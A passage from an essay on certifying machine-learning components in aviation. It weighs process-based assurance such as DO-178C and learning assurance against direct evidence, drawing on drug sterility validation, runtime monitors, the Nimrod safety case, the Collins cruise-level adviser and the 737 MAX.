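Some evidence suggests that such rules can change what firms do. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some of them in the fourteen states that required plants to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. Plants under those laws cut their releases by more than other plants did. An important difference from AI is that the plants had to report their releases, so managers could see whether their plans were working and Bennear could compare the results. A firm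 planning against a failure that may never occur during its tests gets no such feedback. Coglianese and Crum also accept that such rules are useless without firm oversight. If a regulator merely collects plans, firms can satisfy it by writing them well.

### The precedent of sterile medicines

Drug manufacture offers perhaps the best example of an industry that learned to trust a process because it could not test the product. A company that fills vials with an injectable drug needs every vial to be sterile. The test for sterility destroys the vial, so the company can test only a sample, traditionally 20 from a large batch. If 1 percent of the vials are contaminated, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

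1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

A batch that could infect one patient in a hundred would therefore pass more than four times out of five. To catch it with 99 percent probability, the company would have to destroy about 460 vials. For a contamination rate of one in a million, it would have to destroy 4.6 million, probably more than the whole batch.

Regulators responded by requiring manufacturers to validate the process. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2011 guidance describes validation as collecting evidence, from the design stage through commercial production, that a process can consistently deliver a good product. For steam sterilisation, this evidence is very strong. At a given temperature, each period of a fixed length kills about 90 percent of the surviving spores. If a vial starts with a million spores and goes through twelve such periods, the expected number of survivors is 10⁶ × 10⁻¹²,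 or one in a million. Sensors in the chamber confirm that each load received the heat. Few people doubt the calculated figure, although nobody could verify it by testing vials.

One objection is that a drug plant repeats the same process thousands of times, and biology explains why it works, whereas the developers of a runway detector may train dozens of networks and keep one. No law connects the quality of their labels to how often that network will miss a runway, so they have no basis for extrapolating.

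Supporters can reply that conventional software has the same problem. A flight control program is also a single design, and no law connects code reviews with failure rates. Anyone who accepts DO-178C despite this needs a further reason to reject learning assurance, although one can consistently be sceptical about both.

Drug regulators also accept processes that have no neat killing curve. Heat would ruin some medicines, so manufacturers sterilise the ingredients and containers separately and combine them in a very clean room. They validate the operation by filling vials, typically 5,000 or more, with nutrient broth and checking for growth. If nothing grows in 5,000 vials, that result alone supports a contamination rate below roughly one in a thousand. Confidence in a lower rate comes from controls on the air, the equipment and the staff. A machine learning team is in a position much closer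 to this one, with a large but insufficient test and a list of controls on known sources of error.

Training is also easier to repeat than programming. Having twenty teams write the same flight control program would be very expensive, but a developer can train the same network twenty times, with different random starting weights and slightly different data, and measure how much the results vary. EASA's objectives include an analysis of this kind. Developers can also test some suspected causes of failure. If the detector fails in snow and they suspect that the data contains too little of it, they can add snowy pictures, retrain the network and check whether it improves.

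The reply is incomplete because twenty detectors with the same average score may still fail on different rare pictures, and a certifier most needs to know about those rare failures. A manufacturer can use the steam curve to extrapolate from what it can measure to a rate of one in a million. Retraining shows how much the measured scores vary, but there is no comparable way to extrapolate from that result to failures too rare to have appeared in any test.

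## The case that process compliance says little about learned behaviour

The records that DO-178C calls for are informative because people write the software in steps that others can follow. They break each written requirement down until a programmer can work from it, and a reviewer can compare each line of code with the requirement it implements. Critics of learning assurance accept that developers can document a neural network's data and training just as carefully, but object that nobody wrote the rule the network ends up following. The reviewer therefore has no written rule to compare with the requirement, and every record can be in order while the network does something nobody wanted.

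Much of this diagnosis is widely accepted. The committee behind ARP6983/ED-324 began by reviewing the existing aerospace standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance was not enough by itself. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) identifies detailed tracing from requirements to design and structural coverage as two areas where machine learning doesn't fit the standards. The disagreement is over how much the proposed substitutes can prove.

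### The fire valve as a neuron

The cargo fire software shows what changes. Its decision was "if armed and (smoke or heat), open the valve". An artificial neuron can make the same decision by multiplying each input by a weight, adding the results and comparing the sum with a threshold. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the rule could be

open the valve if (2 × armed) + (1 × smoke) + (1 × heat) > 2.5

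When the system is armed, the sum is 3 if one detector reports fire, so the valve opens, and 2 if neither does, so the valve stays shut. The neuron gives the same result as the written code for all eight combinations of inputs.

Suppose training had produced a weight of 3 for "armed" instead of 2. The sum would then pass 2.5 whenever the system was armed, and the gas would escape even without a fire. In the written code, the same mistake would be a missing "and (smoke or heat)", which a reviewer would probably spot at once. In the neuron, the mistake is a 3 in place of a 2, and no single number represents "either detector", because that part of the requirement depends on how all four numbers compare.

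The coverage rule is also weaker for the neuron. The written decision has three conditions, so MC/DC needs four tests. The neuron's code has one condition, whether the sum exceeds 2.5, so MC/DC needs only two: one where the valve opens and one where it doesn't. Smoke with the system armed and smoke with it disarmed satisfy the rule, and the faulty neuron passes both tests. Level A coverage therefore requires no more than Level B coverage here, although the decision is the same.

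An engineer can try every combination of three inputs, but a runway detector may take in hundreds of thousands of pixel values and combine them using millions of weights.

### Requirements that nobody wrote

Nobody can write the low-level requirements that DO-178C calls for if the software is a runway detector. If engineers could specify exactly which arrangements of pixels make a runway, they could program that rule and would not need machine learning. Labelled images take the place of the missing requirements. Each label specifies the correct output for only one image, and training determines what the detector does with images that have no label.

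A network can also acquire the equivalent of a derived requirement during training. For example, a detector might come to depend on the white stripes painted at the end of a runway. This dependence matters as much as the half-second delay in the fire software, especially at an airport with worn paint. But nobody chose it, so nobody will report it to the safety assessors. *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024), a NASA presentation to the FAA, lists as an open question whether anyone can extract a usable specification from a data set.

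Written requirements also have a poor record, though. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), written by an expert committee that advised the US government, says that only a tiny proportion of software failures come from code that departs from its specification. Far more come from mistakes in working out what the software should do. One example is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy winds in 1993. Its software met its specification, which blocked reverse thrust until both the left and right landing gear were compressed. The aircraft skimmed on water for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, and it ran off the runway.

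A team working from recordings of thousands of wet landings might have caught the case that the specification omitted. But the faulty rule at Warsaw was written down, so anyone who read the words "both landing gears" could have asked whether an aircraft might be on the ground without compressing both. A network trained on those recordings could contain an equally bad rule that isn't written anywhere a reviewer could read it.

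### Tracing as far as the data

The FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a set of slides on certifying AI for air traffic management, notes that the links between requirements and data, and between parts of the algorithm and its outputs, may be unclear, and that low-level requirements are particularly hard to trace. The usual substitute is to trace the data, as EASA asks, and the slides also suggest putting the trained weights under configuration management.

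A small project at the University of Stuttgart shows how well this can work. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw described a system that recognises the colour of an LED connected to an aircraft's electronics from the voltage across it at several currents. They considered it for cabin lighting, at Level D, and for emergency lighting, at Level A. They listed the factors that might affect an LED's electrical behaviour, stated the operating conditions, and then measured 20 LEDs of each of four colours 20 times each to capture variation between parts and between measurements. A reviewer can trace every step from the system's purpose to those 1,600 curves. When the network later misread some yellow LEDs at higher temperatures, this record gave the engineers a place to start looking for the cause.

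However, the trail stops at the data set. The log of a training run records what went in and how the scores changed, but not the rule the model learned. How closely the data determines that rule has to be tested by experiment, because record-keeping can't settle it.

### What an inspector can read

In the LED system, a script copies the trained weights into a data file, and a short conventional program does the multiplying and adding. If someone replaced every weight with a random number, the DO-178C review of that program would come out the same, and its statement coverage probably would too. Only a test that compared the network's answers with the correct ones would reveal the change.

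Defenders of process evidence can fairly ask how much reading code ever achieved. The National Research Council cites a 2001 study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney of software already certified to Level A or B. German and Mooney found many serious, safety-related defects that qualified reviewers had missed, and no discernible difference between the two levels.

But German and Mooney found the defects by static analysis, that is, by examining the code without running it. Because the code was readable, somebody had a second chance to find them. A programmer can also correct one line of code and leave the others alone, whereas the usual fix for a faulty network is more data and another training run, which can alter its behaviour anywhere. Interpretability researchers can already say what some parts of some networks respond to, which narrows the difference, but an inspector still can't go through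 a large network weight by weight and mark the mistakes.

### MC/DC's three purposes

All three purposes that Rushby found in the coverage rule depend on the code having parts that a poor set of tests would miss.

For a neural network, full code coverage no longer shows that the tests were thorough. The code that runs a typical image network consists of a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative sums with zero. Almost any picture produces both positive and negative sums, so a single picture executes every statement and takes both branches. Because the test for a negative sum has only one condition, taking both branches also gives full MC/DC.

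The rule also doesn't push developers to write detailed requirements, although it would for the fire software. The requirement "Find the runway" and one photograph already give 100 percent, so the rule gives developers no reason to add detail.

Coverage is also supposed to expose code that serves no requirement. Rapita Systems lists four explanations for a gap: a missing requirement, a missing test, dead code that should be removed, or deactivated code that is intentionally included but shouldn't run in this configuration. Each leads to a specific action. If a network has no coverage gaps, engineers have no reason to look for any of them.

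Some of this can be rebuilt. EASA's check on combinations of operating conditions puts similar pressure on developers, because if the box for wet runways at long range is empty, somebody must decide whether the detector has to work there. Researchers have also adapted MC/DC to neurons so that one test no longer satisfies it, though Neogi thinks it is still unclear what coverage means for a learned component.

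The loss may also be small. The National Research Council reports a survey in which 59 percent of respondents said that MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors, and another 12 percent said it never did. It adds that a stricter coverage rule doesn't necessarily find more faults. But it also cites the computer scientist Tony Hoare's explanation of why testing works better than it should, which is that tests matter mostly because they expose weaknesses in programmers' methods and skills. If Hoare is right, MC/DC's pressure for better requirements was more valuable than the bugs it found, and the coverage figure for a neural network doesn't create that pressure.

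### Unwanted behaviour without stray code

The LED network got every answer right on its training and validation data. The split was random, so almost every LED must have had measurements in both sets, which made the validation easier than it looks. Luettig and colleagues then tested the network on electric motors and empty sockets, and it was wrong every time, usually with the maximum confidence score. It was right 83.3 percent of the time on artificially aged LEDs.

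The network mistakes motors for LEDs because its last layer divides a total probability of 100 percent among the classes it was trained on, so it assigns a colour to any input. Adding a class for "garbage" did not fix this reliably. The project's safety assessment had rated the use of a non-LED device as catastrophic, because it could start a fire. Yet the error does not come from an instruction to treat a motor as an LED, or from an unused branch that a coverage tool could flag, because the same weights process motors and LEDs.

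The engineers added a second network that compresses and then reconstructs each voltage curve. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar device. This check caught the motors and the empty sockets but missed a different type of green LED whose curve resembled that of a blue one.

Luettig and colleagues then tried to argue that the system had three properties that a working group with NASA and the FAA had proposed as a flexible basis for approval. One of these, innocuity, means that any part of the implementation not needed for the intended behaviour has no unacceptable impact. They could not complete the argument because they had no measure of when test data was sufficient and no way to know whether they had listed every source of unintended behaviour.

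A supporter of learning assurance could reasonably count the motors as a success, because careful developers asked what else someone might plug in, tested for it and changed the design. But they found the fault by testing the finished network, and only because somebody had thought of motors. The odd green LED turned up in measurements the team had taken to study temperature.

### The FAA's six characteristics

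The FAA's objection that ARP6983/ED-324 concentrates on development follows the same reasoning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, in technical meetings with industry the agency described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to set requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Example for a runway detector |
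|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Distance between the detected runway edge and the labelled one |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What the detector reports in fog, if the stated conditions exclude fog |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Typical edge error at airports it has never seen |
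| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | The margin of uncertainty around a reported edge |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Movement of the edge when the picture is slightly blurred |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data covers the valid range of inputs | Pictures from every permitted distance and angle |

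The FAA's position implies that an applicant could keep flawless training records and still fail on sensitivity, but the agency holds that position fairly mildly. A reviewer would judge the completeness of the development data largely from the sort of records that EASA requests. The FAA also accepted a description of the training data and procedure as part of the evidence for Collins's cruising-altitude network. It wants process evidence to support measurements of the model, and thinks the draft puts the emphasis the wrong way round.

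The FAA's critics can point to a weakness in the list. Five of the six characteristics describe the finished model, and developers would usually estimate them from a limited number of tests. Those tests would reveal a lot about common errors, but they would not come close to demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. "Behaviour outside the domain" also has no natural limit, since it includes everything the developers decided to leave out.

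### The demand for direct evidence

In 2007 the National Research Council committee made a similar complaint about conventional software, more bluntly than the FAA. The committee said that claiming extraordinary dependability because a developer had followed a particular process was "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". It warned that a rule like the MC/DC requirement can lead to a culture in which companies follow the standard and then assert that their software is dependable, with no direct evidence that it has the required properties.

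The committee wanted developers to start from an explicit claim about the world and justify it. For a radiotherapy machine, the claim might be that the beam never exceeds a certain intensity, and the evidence might be a mechanical interlock with extensive tests showing that it works. Developers could choose their own methods, but they would bear the burden of proof.

Its most damaging example came from computer security. Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme that relies heavily on documentation. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release, and customers kept encountering security holes before and after it ended. Windows Server 2003, which had not yet been evaluated, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities.

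This example is only partly an argument against process. Microsoft attributed the improvement to steps it had added during development, such as analysing likely attacks and running tools that search code for errors. Good practice improved the product, but the certificate was weak evidence of whether that practice had occurred. Learning assurance would need to avoid the same problem. A reviewer who checks labels and camera records is at least looking closer to where faults are likely to be than one who checks documents written for the evaluators.

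The committee also saw value in process, because without disciplined records nobody could show that the software in service was the software the developers had tested. It thought that aviation software's excellent record was probably due largely to a culture of care, which standards like DO-178B may have encouraged. It admitted that there was too little data to support or refute any particular method, which applies to its own preference for explicit claims too.

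Neogi applied the committee's reasoning to machine learning and concluded that more rigorous development will probably produce better components, but that this correlation can't be the only evidence that a given component is safe.

### How a model learns and what it learns

The most forceful critic is Heidy Khlaaf, who has worked on the problem at the security company Trail of Bits and the research organisation AI Now Institute. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) examines the established method for safety-critical software, in which developers use more rigorous techniques when the required safety level is higher. The method assumes that how people design and build a system determines what it does. She argues that the design of a machine learning system "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". She adds that rigorous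 techniques don't eliminate failures even in complex conventional software.

Taken literally, this goes too far, because developers also choose the data, and a detector trained on runways won't learn to detect ships. Khlaaf allows for this and suggests extending formal methods to the data's lineage (where it came from and what happened to it), which is close to what EASA asks developers to record. She also wants conventional discipline for the software around a model, and cites research in which a numerical error in such code led to uncontrolled acceleration. The choice of data narrows what a model might learn, but nobody can yet say by how much, so her point still holds in a weaker form.

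### Models without a stated purpose

Each system discussed so far had one job, and DO-178C depends on that because the safety assessment behind it starts from a known function. A general-purpose AI model might summarise a maintenance log and then answer a question about a drug dose. Without a list of functions, assessors have no failures to grade, so they cannot set an assurance level or the objectives that go with it. EASA's completeness checks fail too, because they compare the data with stated operating conditions, which such a model lacks.

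Khlaaf concludes that the risks of such models have become intractable to evaluate because the models lack an operational design domain. She compares them with aircraft, which regulators approve one design at a time against requirements for that kind of craft. No authority has a procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for use on land, at sea and in the air.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, apply the comparison to military uses. They argue that scores on puzzles and generic tasks can't support a claim that a model is fit for choosing targets or for command and control. They also object to the way AI developers have borrowed the language of safety engineering. Traditionally, a safety case has to meet a risk threshold set outside the case. A team writing flight software today, for example, works to a tolerable failure rate that it did not choose.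 Khlaaf and West say that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead treats the safety case as a source of safety targets. They also criticise promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because the developers neither define nor quantify the phrase. They worry that buyers who recognise the vocabulary will assume the developers' methods are as rigorous as those of traditional safety engineering.

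Some dangers seem to belong to the model itself. A model that can give expert help with a cyberattack has that ability in any product that contains it, and assessing each product separately could miss it. Khlaaf and West accept that tests of general capabilities can be useful, but deny that such tests identify the hazards of a particular use. A developer would need both kinds of assessment, and passing one would be little evidence of passing the other.

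Khlaaf proposes defining a domain for the model. Whoever deploys it would describe the application, the people involved, how data enters and leaves, the groups who might suffer discrimination, and the assets at risk. They would also carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use. A hospital that used a language model only to sort appointment letters could list how sorting might go wrong, decide how serious each failure would be, and set requirements. But the model's developer would have chosen the training data before the hospital defined its conditions, so nobody could have checked then whether the data covered them. The hospital would have to rely mainly on testing the finished model with its own letters.

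## The case for process evidence as one part of a larger safety argument

Some engineers want process records for learned models but don't accept them as proof that a model is safe. They want the developer to write down which claim about the finished system each record supports. Tests have to support the remaining claims, or the design has to keep the model's mistakes from doing harm.

Suppose the developer of a runway detector claims that, in daylight and clear weather, it misplaces the runway by more than 30 metres on fewer than one approach in a thousand. The developer has 4,600 recorded approaches without such an error, enough for 99 percent confidence by Ladkin and Littlewood's arithmetic. But this result means little if the test pictures came from airports in the training set or from a different camera, if the labels were wrong, or if the developer later installed another version of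 the network. Process records can address each of these doubts, and nobody should rely on the test without them. They don't make the detector more accurate, and they can't justify a claim of one in a million.

### The argument inside a standard

A safety case contains claims, evidence and a written argument for how the evidence supports the claims. A developer who follows a standard also has claims, which come from the regulations, and evidence, which comes from meeting the standard's objectives. Rushby concludes that the argument connecting them took place in the committee that wrote the standard. By deciding what evidence to require, the committee's members in effect built a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, but such committees don't usually write the argument down.

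A generic argument may fit a particular system badly, which can lead to needless work in one area and too little scrutiny in another. Rushby points out that the lack of scrutiny can go unnoticed because the evidence only has to satisfy the standard. For example, a developer could report full MC/DC coverage for a neural network and stop there. In a safety case, the same developer would have to write that the tests were thorough because one photograph had exercised all the code, and a reviewer would immediately object.

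Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a large gap between assurance about a process and the integrity of the resulting software. They propose narrowing it with an explicit argument about the product that shows why the evidence gives as much assurance as the software's role demands. According to Rushby, writing a case for each system can also provide stronger assurance at lower cost, because developers can drop work that does not benefit their system, and it leaves them freer to use new methods.

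### How the Nimrod safety case failed

A written argument can also be worthless. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had been declared safe in a safety case completed the year before. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the accident, says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that 40 percent of the risks had not been closed off or properly mitigated, including the fatal one. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel and very hot pipes were close together.

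According to *The Nimrod Review*, the inquiry's report, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The extracts also describe a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base had no part in the work, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

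Critics of process evidence can use this history to criticize safety cases too. A developer can add so much argument to weak evidence that readers think the case is strong because it is long. Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams of safety arguments that were yards long, and he warns that complexity gives people false comfort. He also found that auditors tended to check how a safety case had been produced rather than whether it was right, which makes the safety case another process record.

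Haddon-Cave would still keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. Whoever writes the case should argue that the risks are under control, and say where they are not, rather than set out to show that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave also endorses a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that projects too often lack anyone with the skill to challenge the assumptions in the case. For a runway detector, that person would look for ways the detector could cause an aircraft to end up off the runway.

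### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Any such argument must establish the three Overarching Properties, which Luettig and colleagues tried to demonstrate for their LED system. The table paraphrases the definitions they quote, and its last column gives examples from the cargo fire software.

| Property | What the developer must show | Conventional work that helps to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with the desired behaviour | Reviewers compare the software requirements with the system requirements |
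| Correctness | The implementation matches the defined behaviour in foreseeable operating conditions | Testers run the program against its requirements |
| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not need has no unacceptable impact | Engineers investigate code that no requirements-based test reaches |

Stated this way, each process objective has a purpose that someone can check. Each of the three purposes Rushby found in MC/DC serves one of the properties, so a developer who proposes another technique has to cover all three purposes. However, the properties don't have the status of DO-178C. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, Holloway (2019) cautions that his account is not official guidance and that the working group behind the properties may not agree on every detail.

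The most ambitious attempt to apply them to a neural network is FAA-sponsored research. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) imagine an aircraft that uses cameras and neural networks to align its nose with the centre of the runway after touchdown. They assume the system is Level A to make the exercise as demanding as possible.

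Paul and colleagues tie particular process requirements to the failures they are meant to prevent. For example, ordinary variations in the picture could cause the network to make errors, so they require the training data to include every known variation of this kind that could affect the output, apart from deliberate attacks. A reviewer who finds that the developers left out pictures with glare can see which failure has not been addressed. Like EASA, Paul and colleagues also keep the data used for development separate from the data used to qualify the finished network.

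They had more trouble with innocuity, because nobody can tell which requirement a given part of a neural network serves. They therefore ask developers to identify every way the network could fail and counter each one with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. If the developers succeed, no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect.

The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on the list of failures being complete. Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is hard to prove for a system working in the real world. This is the most serious form of the critics' objection, because a valid deduction can rest on a premise that nobody can establish. But the premise is written down, so a reviewer can challenge it. A developer who had only satisfied a list of objectives might never have stated it.

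### A simple monitor beside a complex network

Designers can also try to make a network's failures harmless. A runtime monitor is a simple separate component that watches the network and blocks or replaces unsafe outputs. Rushby notes that a monitor turns a wrong action into a loss of function, which is often less dangerous. For the runway detector, the monitor might compare the reported position of the runway with one calculated from satellite navigation and surveyed coordinates. That calculation might be too coarse to land by but accurate enough to reveal a 30-metre error. If the two positions disagree, the aircraft climbs away and tries again.

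Suppose testing has shown that the detector makes such an error on at most 1 approach in 1,000. Assessors also judge that the monitor has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that could let a dangerous error through. Then

P(both fail) ≤ 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

To support the same figure by testing alone, the developer would need 4.6 million approaches without a failure, compared with 4,600 for the detector.

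The multiplication is based on the same reasoning as Littlewood's for the backup system at Sizewell B, because whether the monitor contains a fault does not depend on the scene in front of the camera. The formula is also conservative, since it assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every error the detector makes.

Process evidence about the monitor contributes a factor of a thousand to this result. A program that compares two positions can be short, with written requirements and code that a reviewer can read, so DO-178C works as intended. Engineers may also be able to prove the program correct. Rushby thinks this combination could plausibly give a useful probability of perfection.

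But the two estimates have to be separate. Suppose the people who wrote the requirements forgot that an aircraft may approach with one wing low in a crosswind. The training and test pictures might then all be taken with the wings level, and the monitor's geometry might be wrong when one wing is low. If the detector failed on one approach in ten whenever the monitor was imperfect for this reason, the bound would be 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. This is a hundred times worse than the original figure, even though neither program caused the other to fail.

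Even if the estimates are sound, "once in a million" is an average over two situations. Most likely the monitor is perfect, and the pair never fails in this way. But there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the monitor has a fault, and then the pair might fail as often as the detector alone. In that case, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each making 1,500 landings a year, could have 150 such failures in 150,000 landings each year.

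The result also falls short of the strictest aviation targets. If each flight lasts two hours and ends in one landing, one failure in a million landings is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. That is well within the limit for a major failure, but five times the limit for a hazardous one and 500 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Meeting the catastrophic target with the same detector would require the monitor to have at most about a two-in-a-million chance of being imperfect, a judgement so precise that few engineers would defend it.

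Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose this one rejects 1 percent of good approaches because the satellite position is slightly off. The fleet would make about 1,500 needless climbs a year, ten times the number of real errors the monitor could catch. Each climb uses fuel and adds to the crew's workload, and pilots who see ten false alarms for every real one may stop trusting the system. The designers could allow a larger disagreement before the alarm sounds, but then the monitor would miss more real errors.

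All of this assumes a rule that a simple program can check and a safe action to take when the network breaks it. Collision avoidance has such a rule, which is to stay far enough from the other aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a backup program each planned a way around an approaching aircraft. A monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the plans and chose between them. The demonstration included a network that the engineers had deliberately made defective.

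Other tasks can't be monitored so simply. A monitor that checked whether a network had missed a vehicle on the runway would itself have to recognise vehicles. If a language model summarises a maintenance log, a simple program can check the summary's length, but not whether it left out an important defect. AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, asked as one of its certification questions whether simple monitors can work for all machine learning applications, and these examples suggest that they can't.

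Paul and colleagues used three cameras in their runway system, each with its own perception system, because a network with only its own camera and training cannot check its answer to an unfamiliar picture. They required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three perception systems disagreed for ten consecutive cycles. This would catch errors that differ between the networks, but if the networks had learned from similar pictures, they might all make the same mistake and agree on it. Announcing a failure is also of limited use on an aircraft with no pilot, one of the arrangements they consider, because the aircraft must still be steered after touchdown.

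### Collins's cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on such a combination of evidence for a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, which replaced a conventional algorithm. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins chose this function, called Recommended Cruise Level, deliberately. Because the function was at Level D and the pilot made every decision, Collins and the FAA could work out what evidence a learned model requires with little risk to a flight.

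Collins submitted its evidence in a white paper. The paper covered the network's architecture, operating conditions and test results, as well as how Collins collected and selected the training data and which tools and settings it used in training.

The FAA handled the proposal through an issue paper, its usual way of settling a certification question that existing guidance doesn't cover. The approved paper, SP06883WI-Q, sets out how this evidence can satisfy the airworthiness rules. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

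Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that novel machine learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the case, which records an agreed method of showing compliance, not the approval of a finished product. Darren Cofer, one of the three authors, also works for Collins.

The agreement relied little on process evidence. In his 2023 slides, Cofer explains that Level D treats software as a black box. The developer tests it against its requirements, says very little about how it works inside, and does not have to address unintended functions. For a learned model, he suggested adding the operating conditions, the data sets and the basic architecture, which is close to what the white paper contained. Testing can also provide most of the evidence at this level, because 4,600 hours without a failure would support the tolerable failure rate,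 and a developer could run those hours in simulation.

Above Level D, unintended functions matter, and Cofer's proposals depend on the network's complexity. He thought small networks might be acceptable even at Level A if they took a few numerical inputs with known limits. Their developers would need to follow a full learning assurance process and justify the absence of unintended behaviour by proof, other mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data.

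Dense testing might be possible for a network as small as the cruise adviser. If it had five inputs and the developers tried 50 values of each, a computer running a thousand combinations a second would finish all of them, about 312 million, in less than four days. Someone would still have to show that nothing surprising happened between the tested values. Dense testing is impossible for a camera picture with hundreds of thousands of pixels, and no older algorithm supplies the right answer for each picture. Cofer said that complex networks could not yet meet these objectives. The Collins agreement is therefore good evidence that a regulator will consider a tailored argument, but almost no evidence about whether a runway detector could qualify at Level A or B. The draft of ARP6983/ED-324 also leaves out those levels.

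### What a tailored argument can lose

People who favour a common standard worry that, without one, every developer would have to start from scratch. A standards committee includes engineers who have seen many projects go wrong, while a developer's own argument covers only what one team has thought of. A team that has never found nearly identical pictures in its training and test sets may not think to check for them, and its safety case will seem just as convincing without that check. Rushby partly agrees, saying that standards provide a solid floor and that the committees and skills around them may give stronger support than a solitary safety case can, particularly when parts of that case are new.

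A tailored argument also leaves open how much evidence is enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA, sets out the kinds of evidence that a learned component needs, from its requirements and data to its final integration, but does not address how much is sufficient for a given level of criticality. DO-178C, by contrast, sets the same 62 objectives for all Level C software, although nobody has fully explained them. Without an agreed minimum, a regulator has to judge each case from scratch, and an applicant under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to argue that its evidence is enough.

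Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises people who think complying with a standard is enough, as well as people who write assurance cases but ignore the knowledge in standards. He thinks it is sensible to combine standards with assurance cases. Paul and colleagues combine them by allowing DO-178C for the conventional software around a network and using the Overarching Properties for the network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that included runtime assurance, still recommends new standards written for AI.

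ARP6983/ED-324 could supply process evidence for a larger safety argument once it is published. Developers would use its objectives as a list of known mistakes to rule out, then state which claim each objective supports and which claims need other evidence. One mistake on every developer's list would be putting pictures from the same landing in both the training and test sets. The safety case would connect the rule against this to the test result that depends on it.

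## How much assurance DO-178 has given conventional software

Aviation has a good safety record, but it is much harder to tell how much DO-178 contributed to it. People who want process standards for learned models often cite this record, arguing that if DO-178 made ordinary flight software safe, a similar standard might do the same for a runway detector.

In 2011 Rushby wrote that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error, at least where airlines and air traffic control worked to North American or Western European standards. Software had also prevented crashes. Half of all aviation deaths used to occur when disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground, and a software-dependent warning system had largely ended such accidents. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, made a similar claim about a world fleet of more than 22,000 jets. If each aircraft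 flies 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of that size flies a billion hours in about 15 years.

The claim depends on what counts as a software failure. The Airbus that ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993 doesn't count, because its software did what its specification required. Some of the safety attributed to software is also due to pilots. In 2005 a unit that supplies speed and motion data failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth and upset the aircraft, but the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worried that aviation had relied less on automation than people supposed.

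### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX crashes near Jakarta in October 2018 and near Addis Ababa in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor led flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large.

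The FAA (2020) listed the problems that Boeing had to correct before the aircraft could fly again. The table gives those that concern the software's original behaviour.

| What the original software did | What Boeing changed |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one angle sensor, although the aircraft had two | MCAS uses both sensors, so one false reading should not set it off |
| While the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting it | MCAS acts only once each time the angle becomes too large |
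| Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position | MCAS stops while the pilot still has enough control over the nose |
| An alert that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The alert works on every 737 MAX |

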